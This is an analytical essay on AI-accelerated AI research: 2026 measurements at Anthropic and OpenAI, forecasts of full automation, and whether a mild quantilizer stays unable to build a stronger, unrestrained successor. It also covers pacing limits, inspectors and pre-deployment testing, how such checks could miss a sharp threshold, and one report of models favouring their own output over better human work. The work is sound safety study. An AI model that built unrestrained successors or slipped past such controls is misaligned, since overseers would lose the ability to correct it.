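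On this view, a very fast takeoff usually has no vertical asymptote, meaning that progress doesn't become infinite in a finite time. Ord describes a plausible course in which progress starts as an exponential at a human pace, then grows faster than exponentially while AI shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before, and it finally levels off near some limit.

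### What a measurement can show

Both of Ord's conditions, and the matching condition for the continuous equation, concern the whole future course of the process, but a measurement covers only a short stretch of it. Gains that are accelerating now may hit a ceiling next year, and gains that are slowing now may pick up after a new discovery. A local measurement therefore can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation.

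Even a clear pattern of rising growth rates doesn't establish that capability will reach an asymptote. If capability A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never reach an asymptote. Yet fitting the equation dA/dt = kA^r to those three months would give an exponent r above 1, which implies one.

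Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. It would also help to know whether the exponent is rising and how far generation times can fall. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. This seems sensible, because a laboratory can time its own training cycle far more easily than it can measure λ/β, and a falling generation time would be informative under almost any model.

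### Efficiency and new abilities

The largest omission in these models is that A usually measures how efficiently AI does what it already does, and not how intelligent it is, because efficiency is much easier to define. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally able researcher. Ord therefore calls the result a labor explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. This result may be a lower limit on what would happen, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that helped more.

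Forethought tries to include new abilities by converting them into efficiency. An improvement counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar conversion. In rough older estimates they cite, one extra point on the Epoch index is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies.

Such a rate works for small differences, but it breaks down when a task is beyond a weaker system no matter how many copies are running. For example, a thousand people who can't follow a proof individually still can't follow it as a group. If the next advance in AI needs an ability of that kind, the model may show a rapid increase in labor when research is making no progress. The model could also underestimate progress, because one new ability could open up a line of research that no amount of extra labor would have reached. Forethought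 itself says that new abilities have recently done much more than efficiency to make AI useful.

Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at work that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as making algorithms faster, without improving as much at planning or learning from experience. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. They add that a narrow system might find a method that makes the next one broad, such as a way for models to learn from much less data.

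The models also provide almost no information about break-even. The basic equation assumes that AI can do the research as well as people can, and the versions with partial automation take the share of research AI can do as given. An estimate of r therefore helps show how quickly successors would improve once AI can build them, but not how close any particular system is to building one unaided.

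## What automated AI research has shown so far

By late 2026, two of the leading companies had measurements of how much AI speeds up their research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and OpenAI published success rates for the work its researchers hand to AI agents. At both companies, AI did much of the work while people chose the problems and judged the results. A critical threshold and a gradual takeover of research work by AI ought to look different in such a period, though perhaps only slightly.

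### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

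The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years up to October 2025.

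The figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep and 1.9 an overestimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may be misleading.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI's speed-up factor would be 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

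People can also accelerate AI progress without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thought causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to the current pace, after AI's contribution had grown.

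Outsiders can't check that judgment. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the process and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

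The public evidence makes it fairly likely that progress at Anthropic sped up, but gives much weaker support for the factor of two. The evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that nobody knows how well the findings carry over to more complex work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

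### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in a new Anthropic family above Opus. Anthropic calculates that it scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year on the same index, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above that trend, which is within the margin of error. This suggests that much of the sudden jump came from Mythos being a bigger model. If faster research had caused all of it, Opus 4.7 would probably have scored further above the trend.

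A single jump can look like acceleration. If the old trend had continued and one model had added an extra 5.8 points, the index would have risen by 19.4 points in a year, or 1.4 times the old pace. The following year, it would have risen by 13.6 points again.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone are consistent with this explanation, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because they continue along a steeper line. Anthropic's earlier estimate from the index was about 1.7, and METR's estimate, which includes more recent internal models, is 1.9.

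The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and reached an intermediate view. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. On Anthropic's old trend, this would add about 28 points in a year, 22 from the slope and 5.8 from the jump. A slope 1.9 times the earlier one with no jump would add 26. With so few models, the data can hardly distinguish the two fits. But the slope rises in both, which counts against the idea that everything changed with one model.

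### From twice the pace to ten times the labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress may require a much larger gain in what researchers can do. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from better methods. Suppose methods and compute each used to supply half the progress. To double the total from 1 to 2, the contribution from methods must triple from 0.5 to 1.5. If methods used to supply two-thirds, their contribution must rise to 2.5 times its previous level. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

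Better methods come from researchers' labor and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, output rises with the square root of labor, so raising output two to three times takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that the labor gain needed is about tenfold, meaning that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models.

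The result depends heavily on the first number. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to METR's range, assuming that methods previously supplied half the progress.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Progress in methods | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
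| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The calculation also counts all of AI's help as labor. If AI helps researchers choose more informative experiments, the same chips yield more progress, and a smaller gain in labor would be enough.

Estimates from earlier in the year were far below a tenfold speed-up. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, puts the speed-up for research engineering at 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 soon afterward. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be as happy with no AI and employees who could do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. It calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful in April. Kwa (2026) inferred a gain of more than twofold from merged code in a METR note, but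 others at METR disagreed with the note's assumptions.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of that work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Answers to one question rose from 1.3 for March 2025, which respondents estimated from memory, to 2 for March 2026. Those memories may be unreliable. In an experiment METR ran between February and June 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower (Becker, Rush et al., 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The survey and the experiment covered different people, and speed isn't the same as value, but respondents remembered a gain for nearly the same months in which the experiment measured a slowdown.

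METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and got unreliable results, partly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the experiment would underestimate its benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

The labor gain at Anthropic could have risen from below two to about ten within the year, or one of Cotra's steps could be wrong. A gain of three or four by autumn would fit the lower estimates of the pace and be a smaller change from the spring.

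### The tasks OpenAI hands to agents

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

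OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In March they had completed 23%.

A doubled success rate sounds like a sharp change, but the half-life model that Ord proposed gives a calmer reading. Under that model, an agent with a success rate of s on tasks of length t succeeds half the time on tasks of length

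H = t × ln(0.5)/ln(s).

For three-hour tasks, 23% gives an H of 1.4 hours and 46% gives 2.7 hours. H therefore grew 1.9-fold in seven months, which nearly matches the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025. The model is rough, and so is the conversion, because the mix of tasks has changed. Still, these figures don't suggest that agents improved faster at research tasks than they had been improving at software tasks.

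The average covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. It could rise as they learn which tasks agents do well, or fall as they hand over harder ones. OpenAI says its agents are taking on increasingly complex tasks, so the agents may have improved more than the figures suggest.

AI agents' success varies greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but only 25% of the coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models for users. If a project needed four pieces of inference code, each with an independent 25% chance of success, an agent working alone would succeed 0.4% of the time. With a researcher to repair the failures, the same agent would save a lot of time.

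OpenAI's researchers evidently find the help worth paying for. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. The median comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, in the range of a well-paid engineer's salary. This spending is further evidence against Good's idea that machines would be of little use below the critical size.

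But OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as much as these measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### The fall in pretraining loss

Models eventually score near the maximum on benchmarks, and they can train on similar questions. Pretraining loss, measured after the first stage of training, is less prone to both problems. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

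This is surprising because the usual scaling laws predict a slowdown. In a simple version of these laws, every tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute times the efficiency of the methods) removes the same fraction of the loss. If that fraction is 10%, a loss of 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, and each drop is smaller than the last.

Under such a law, a fall seven times faster would require at least seven times as many tenfold increases in effective compute each year. A company whose effective compute had been growing tenfold a year would need at least ten-millionfold growth a year instead. Nobody has enough chips for that, so something other than scale must have changed.

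The curve alone doesn't show what caused the improvement. AI could have found it or sped up the people who did, or people could have found a better architecture or better training data largely by themselves. The models may also now be trained on more text like the test text. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and a model trained on more code of that kind would predict it better without improving as much at everything else.

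In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's losses, which also fall over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In that stage, models learn to solve science problems and write code, which are the skills that matter most for building a successor.

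Of the measurements from 2026, the loss curve looks most like a break. It shows that a trend can bend sharply during ordinary work by people and AI together, which is some evidence against the view that progress is smooth. But a bend in one input is far from a chain reaction, and it would be better evidence of one if it made later improvements arrive faster.

### Work that benchmarks miss

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. Its report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

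The weaknesses were mostly in judgment. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would be a serious fault in a system building a successor, because the system would sometimes discard an improvement.

These results limit what METR's index can show, since AECI is the same kind of index. If two models with equal scores can be 17 points apart on real research, an index rising twice as fast doesn't imply that research ability is also rising twice as fast. Automatic grading causes a similar problem for software. METR found in March that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software repair benchmark.

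The grades also illustrate how a model can improve steadily while still failing every task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% but met the standard on no task. If its successors improve by a few points each, the number of tasks that meet the standard might stay near zero for a while and then rise quickly. Epoch's tests are consistent both with a system that is far from replacing a researcher and with one that is a few model generations from doing so.

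Counting discoveries provides a check that doesn't rely on test questions. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR did this using public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Of the three, only algorithms bear directly on building AI. Mathematics and cybersecurity have clear tests of success, so a rise there could come from systems that are still poor at deciding which experiment to run. Discoveries also become public some time after the work that produced them, so recent changes are slow to appear in the records.

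In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of publicly available models that measuring capabilities is becoming harder as models improve.

### Anthropic's line at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when stronger models call for stronger precautions, defines its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra's description of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

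In August, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products and that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speedup had reached a factor of two (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but admitted that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

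METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

By early November, Anthropic had told investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, because METR found a doubling and attributed most of it to AI.

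Cotra's reading seems reasonable, although the policy's wording is ambiguous. METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's average, a factor of 1.9 falls to 1.7. The second condition is also ambiguous. If AI must supply a doubling by itself, METR's 80% figure implies a factor of only about 1.7, but if AI only has to be the main cause, 80% is enough. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is also too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

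METR had raised related objections to Anthropic's earlier argument in its review of the company's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It criticized a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it. A limit on the pace of progress addresses that possibility, which a test for full automation would miss.

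None of this is evidence of a natural threshold, because these lines were chosen. Anthropic chose a factor of two because it wanted a warning, and a company that chose 1.5 would have crossed its line sooner with the same models and research. In the simple model with people and AI, progress reaches twice the human pace when AI does half the work, and nothing else changes at that point. OpenAI's "research intern" and the common loss-based limits that Pachocki has proposed are also chosen lines.

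### Testing the two pictures

If Yudkowsky is right, early systems may be very good at parts of AI research, but we should expect them to run out of improvements and people to limit the overall pace until AI systems gain some further ability. Christiano expected even AI systems that are weak researchers to speed up the work.

On this point the evidence favors Christiano. AI seems to have made a large difference to progress at Anthropic while people still directed the research. OpenAI's success rates also roughly followed an old trend. Anyone who expected almost no overall effect until the last missing piece was in place should have been surprised.

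Many people who lean toward gradual progress were also surprised. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. They underestimated how fast AI's contribution would grow, but this doesn't settle whether it grows smoothly, since gradual progress can be fast or slow.

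Other observations fit both views. The gap between 79% on one kind of task and 25% on another is what Yudkowsky's first premise describes, but Christiano also expected AI's abilities to be uneven. The poor judgment in Epoch's tests could be the one missing skill that holds back the rest, or a skill that lags but is catching up. Knowing whether grades for research judgment rise steadily from one model to the next would help, but Epoch's results come from a single round of tests and can't show this.

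The speed-up factor also doesn't show whether progress has become self-sustaining. In the nuclear comparison, the total number of improvements settles at 1/(1 − k) times the number people make, so a factor of 1.7 implies a k of about 0.4, well below the critical value of 1. But the simple model with people and AI also reaches 1.7 after a little more than five years, and in that model k can be 2 from the start. A speed-up of 1.7 is therefore consistent both with a process that would die out without people and with one that would continue without them, though slowly at first.

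The two models' predictions would diverge if the human contribution stopped growing. Below criticality, with k fixed at 0.4, the pace would settle at 1.7 times what people could do alone. In the other model, it would keep rising by about 10% a year. METR's steeper slope since October 2025 doesn't show which model is right, because a one-time increase in k would make the slope rise once and then stay constant. A second rise in 2027, without faster growth in chips or staff, would be much stronger evidence that improvements are helping to produce later ones.

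The most useful finding on break-even is METR's qualitative conclusion, reported by Chan and Huamani, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously. A system that can't do those parts alone can't build its equal alone, so Anthropic's models of October 2026 were probably still below break-even. Anthropic's researchers also described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

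## How long a mild system's inability lasts

A quantilizer about as able as Anthropic's models of October 2026 would probably still be unable to create a dangerous successor. How long that remains true depends on p, the probability that an ordinary action creates one, because the quantilizer's own probability of creating one is at most p/q per decision.

If q = 0.01 again and p starts at one in a million, the limit is one in ten thousand. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured p. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, discusses a similar difficulty in how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

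### Three paths for p

The value of p rises when developers replace the system with a more capable version, and also when its tools or the published methods improve.

On the gradual picture, suppose p doubles every four months. It has to grow ten-thousandfold to equal q, which takes 13.3 doublings, or about 53 months. The limit is then 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. If AI progress is twice as fast and p doubles every two months as a result, the guarantee lasts about 27 months.

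If there is a critical threshold, p stays at one in a million until the system gains some missing ability, then jumps to, say, 0.05. That would happen if people with a working tool tried to build a dangerous successor in one action out of ten, and half of those attempts succeeded. The ratio p/q would then be 5, which places no limit on a probability, since probabilities can't exceed 1. Until the day of the jump, p/q would stay at one in ten thousand, so no trend in p would give any warning.

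A third path lies between these two. Suppose one in a hundred ordinary actions is an attempt, each attempt is a long project, and the success rate falls with project length as in Ord's half-life model. A success rate of 0.01% then means the project is about 13 times as long as the tasks the system completes half the time. Each time that task length doubles, the success rate becomes its square root, rising from 0.01% to 1%, then 10%, then 32%. With these numbers, the quantilizer's limit equals the success rate.

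| Months | Limit if p doubles every 4 months | Limit if task length doubles every 4 months | Limit with a threshold at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 0.08% | 32% | 0.01% |
| 24 | 0.64% | 87% | none |
| 36 | 5% | 98% | none |
| 53 | none | over 99% | none |

The four-month doubling roughly matches a trend in real data. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the doubling time of METR's task-length trend at 4 to 4.5 months. Because that trend describes task length, it supports the middle column of limits more than the first. If building a successor is a single long project with no partial successes, steady progress of the kind Christiano predicts could therefore remove most of the protection within a year or so.

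Even on the slow path, the system could create a dangerous successor well before 53 months, because it makes many decisions. If it makes 100 independent decisions a month and each carries the full risk that the limit allows, the chance that it has created a dangerous successor reaches one half after about 15 months. If p doubles every two months, the chance reaches one half after about nine months.

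Designers could respond by making the system milder. To hold the limit at one in ten thousand while p doubles every four months, they would have to double q just as often. After about 27 months q would reach 1, and the quantilizer would be a plain imitator that could not be made any milder.

### Capability gaps in calendar time

Developers may find it easier to think of the protection as a gap between today's system and one that could build a stronger successor. They can measure this gap in months of progress at the pace before AI contributed much to AI research. If progress runs steadily at twice that pace, a 24-month gap closes in 12 months.

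The pace may not stay at two, and Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound. If the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles every year, the progress made in T years, measured in years at the old pace, is

2(2^T − 1)/ln 2.

This reaches two years' worth when T is 0.76, so the same gap closes in about nine months.

| Gap at the old pace | Time at a constant doubled pace | Time if the doubled pace doubles again each year |
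|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 53 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 120 months | 60 months | 26 months |

When progress compounds, a larger gap adds little time. A system ten years short of the dangerous level at the old pace stays below that level only 17 months longer than a system two years short. Designers who misjudge the gap by several years may therefore be wrong about the date by only a few months.

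The conversion also works for a threshold if someone knows where it is. The conversion also assumes that the mild system's competence at building successors rises along with AI in general. If its owners never upgraded it, the system would fall behind, and only the tools and methods around it would improve.

### Forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project uses the term *Superhuman AI Researcher* for AI that can do all of AI research. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that they all expected the milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo,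 who expected full automation soonest of the group, had given only even odds that it would come before 2029.

Their simple methods gave a fairly narrow range of dates:

| Method | Full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
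| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much more work they get done | mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The largest reason for the update was METR's finding at Anthropic, and two of the methods extend Anthropic's data or its staff's reports. The February date is also weak because it comes from the few model runs that reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Even with its most aggressive settings, the group's model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance. A model that missed the past three months so badly may not predict the next three well. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

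Other extrapolations give similar dates. Mowshowitz quotes one by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view by drawing on mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, possibly in only a couple of months, and to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main argument is that current systems excel at well-defined problems that reward persistence and wide knowledge. He adds that AI companies mostly care whether a method works in practice, and care less about new theory than mathematicians do. This is a good reason to expect AI to find many small improvements,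 but it is less convincing for decisions such as which large experiment to run, where testing the answer can take weeks and cost a great deal.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that a feedback loop in software alone would produce extreme superintelligence within three years. He sees too little evidence that better AI can keep getting more research out of a fixed stock of chips for long. Patel reports Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040, but this figure does not seem to be limited to AI research, so it is not directly comparable with Kokotajlo's view that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Much of Erdil's doubt is about how far progress would go once AI could do the research, so someone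 could share that doubt and still expect the inability to end soon.

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, also thinks the danger could be close. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

An AI that can replace the best researchers at a laboratory can presumably build its own equal with that laboratory's chips. It could probably do so, more slowly, somewhat before reaching that level, so full automation is a late sign that inability has ended. A mild system with an office worker's computer and budget might stay unable for longer because it couldn't afford the training run.

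### When AI research is the system's job

All these estimates of p assume that building AI is a rare activity in the base distribution. This assumption is reasonable for a system that does accounting or runs a warehouse. But if a company uses a quantilizer as an AI researcher, the base distribution consists of what AI researchers do, which routinely includes building stronger models.

A quantilizer is unlikely to hand its work to a maximizer if that action is rare in the base distribution. In an AI laboratory, however, training and using more capable systems is routine. If one action in ten helped to create a stronger model, and we counted every such action as dangerous, p would be 0.1. For any q of 0.1 or less, the guarantee would then provide no protection, even on the first day.

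A mild system's inability to build a successor alone does little to prevent one here, because the system has colleagues who can finish what it can't. Patel cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude is not a mild system, but a company that replaced it with quantilizers would presumably want them to do the same work.

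A mild researcher can add danger even if the company would have built the stronger model anyway. The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution, and a quantilizer that copies ordinary researchers does roughly what they would have done, so part of the danger would exist without it. But it works faster than they do, and it favors the projects that score best, which will often be the ones that yield the most capable successor. This adds danger if people needed the lost time to make that successor safe.

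### Stronger and unrestrained

A dangerous successor in this sense is more capable than its builder and pursues its goals without the builder's restraint. A mild system's inability to build something more capable than itself protects only against the first of these properties.

Building an unrestrained system has always been easy. A student can write a small program that searches for the highest score in a game, and it is harmless because it is weak. Changing about one line of code turns a quantilizer into a maximizer over the plans it has already sampled, by making it pick the best plan instead of drawing from the top 1%. Restraint has to be added, so a builder who forgets it or finds it inconvenient ends up with an unrestrained system.

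Let b be the chance that a research project produces a stronger successor, and u the share of those successors that are unrestrained. Then p = bu for each project. For the accountant, b is tiny, so p is tiny whatever u is, but for the AI researcher, b is close to 1, so p is small only if u is small. If the quantilizer chooses a whole project at once with q = 0.01, u must be one in a million to keep its limit at one in ten thousand. Quantilizers remain mostly theoretical, so in current practice u is presumably close to 1.

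Designers can at least act on u directly. They could remove from the base distribution every project that trains a successor without a matching restraint, and have an inspector look for any they missed. An inspector who misses one unrestrained successor in a thousand reduces u from 1 to 0.001. The limit is then 10%, which is still high. A second inspector with the same record would lower the limit to 0.01% if the two made independent mistakes, but a successor odd enough to fool one would probably fool the other more than one time in a thousand.

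Taylor proposed a similar but more general idea, *targeted-impact* quantilization. As MIRI describes it, designers specify a domain in which the system must have little impact and leave it free to have a large impact elsewhere. For a mild researcher, the domain might be how its successors choose their actions. Designers would still have to define that domain precisely enough to cover a maximizer that a successor builds in turn.

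Unlike inability, this kind of protection doesn't disappear merely because AI gets better at research, but it does get harder to maintain. Song and colleagues found that the same checker had more trouble spotting a stronger writer's mistakes, and a company in a hurry may decide that restraint reduces performance too much.

### A wide margin or repeated measurement

Anyone who believes in a critical threshold should keep mild systems well below it, because nobody knows where it is. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and that the driver has to stop.

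If the threshold is real, a calculation supports him. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next 24 months of progress at the old pace. To keep the chance of crossing it below 5%, developers would have to stop within 1.2 months of such progress, which is about 18 days at the doubled pace.

If AI contributes gradually, this policy rules out systems whose risk developers could have measured and accepted. It also encourages developers to treat every system below the line as safe, even though a system far too weak to build its equal can help people build a stronger one. A company could keep its systems' unaided ability well below the line and still reach dangerous successors as soon as it would have otherwise.

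If this ability grows gradually, there is more reason to test often and to limit how much AI contributes to AI research. This view fits a passage by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Lifland quotes (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum, from speeding up calculations on chips to AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. He writes that AI can't yet build its successor without humans but may be able to soon. The full essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls for laws that include speed limits to prevent this extreme, and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

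*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor. They could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The proposal lets training continue in the meantime, partly because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

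Tests like these work well if p rises slowly. If one action in a hundred is an attempt and p doubles every four months, a series of 300 trial attempts should produce its first success around month 20, when the limit is about 0.3%. That leaves almost three years before the guarantee is empty. On the path where task length doubles, the same series would produce about three successes at month 4 and thirty at month 8, so the testers would have to act within months. Three hundred attempts to train a leading model would cost far too much, so the testers would have to use smaller projects instead.

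If there is a sharp threshold, the tests find nothing until the system has crossed it. Testing before use would still catch a jump that happened during training, as long as testers gave the system the same tools and computing power it would have at work. It would miss a later jump, for example if the owner doubled the system's computing power and so lowered the competence it needed to build a stronger successor. Trends from weaker versions could also mislead testers. *Embedded Agency* points out that some failures can't be seen at low levels of optimization, because adversaries that arise from a system's own search don't appear until the search is powerful enough.

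Developers could also agree on a common limit, such as the one Pachocki has proposed, based partly on perplexity (another form of pretraining loss). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but prefer other methods, and they warn that developers could game the measure. Another problem is that better scaffolds and post-training could raise a mild system's p without changing its loss.

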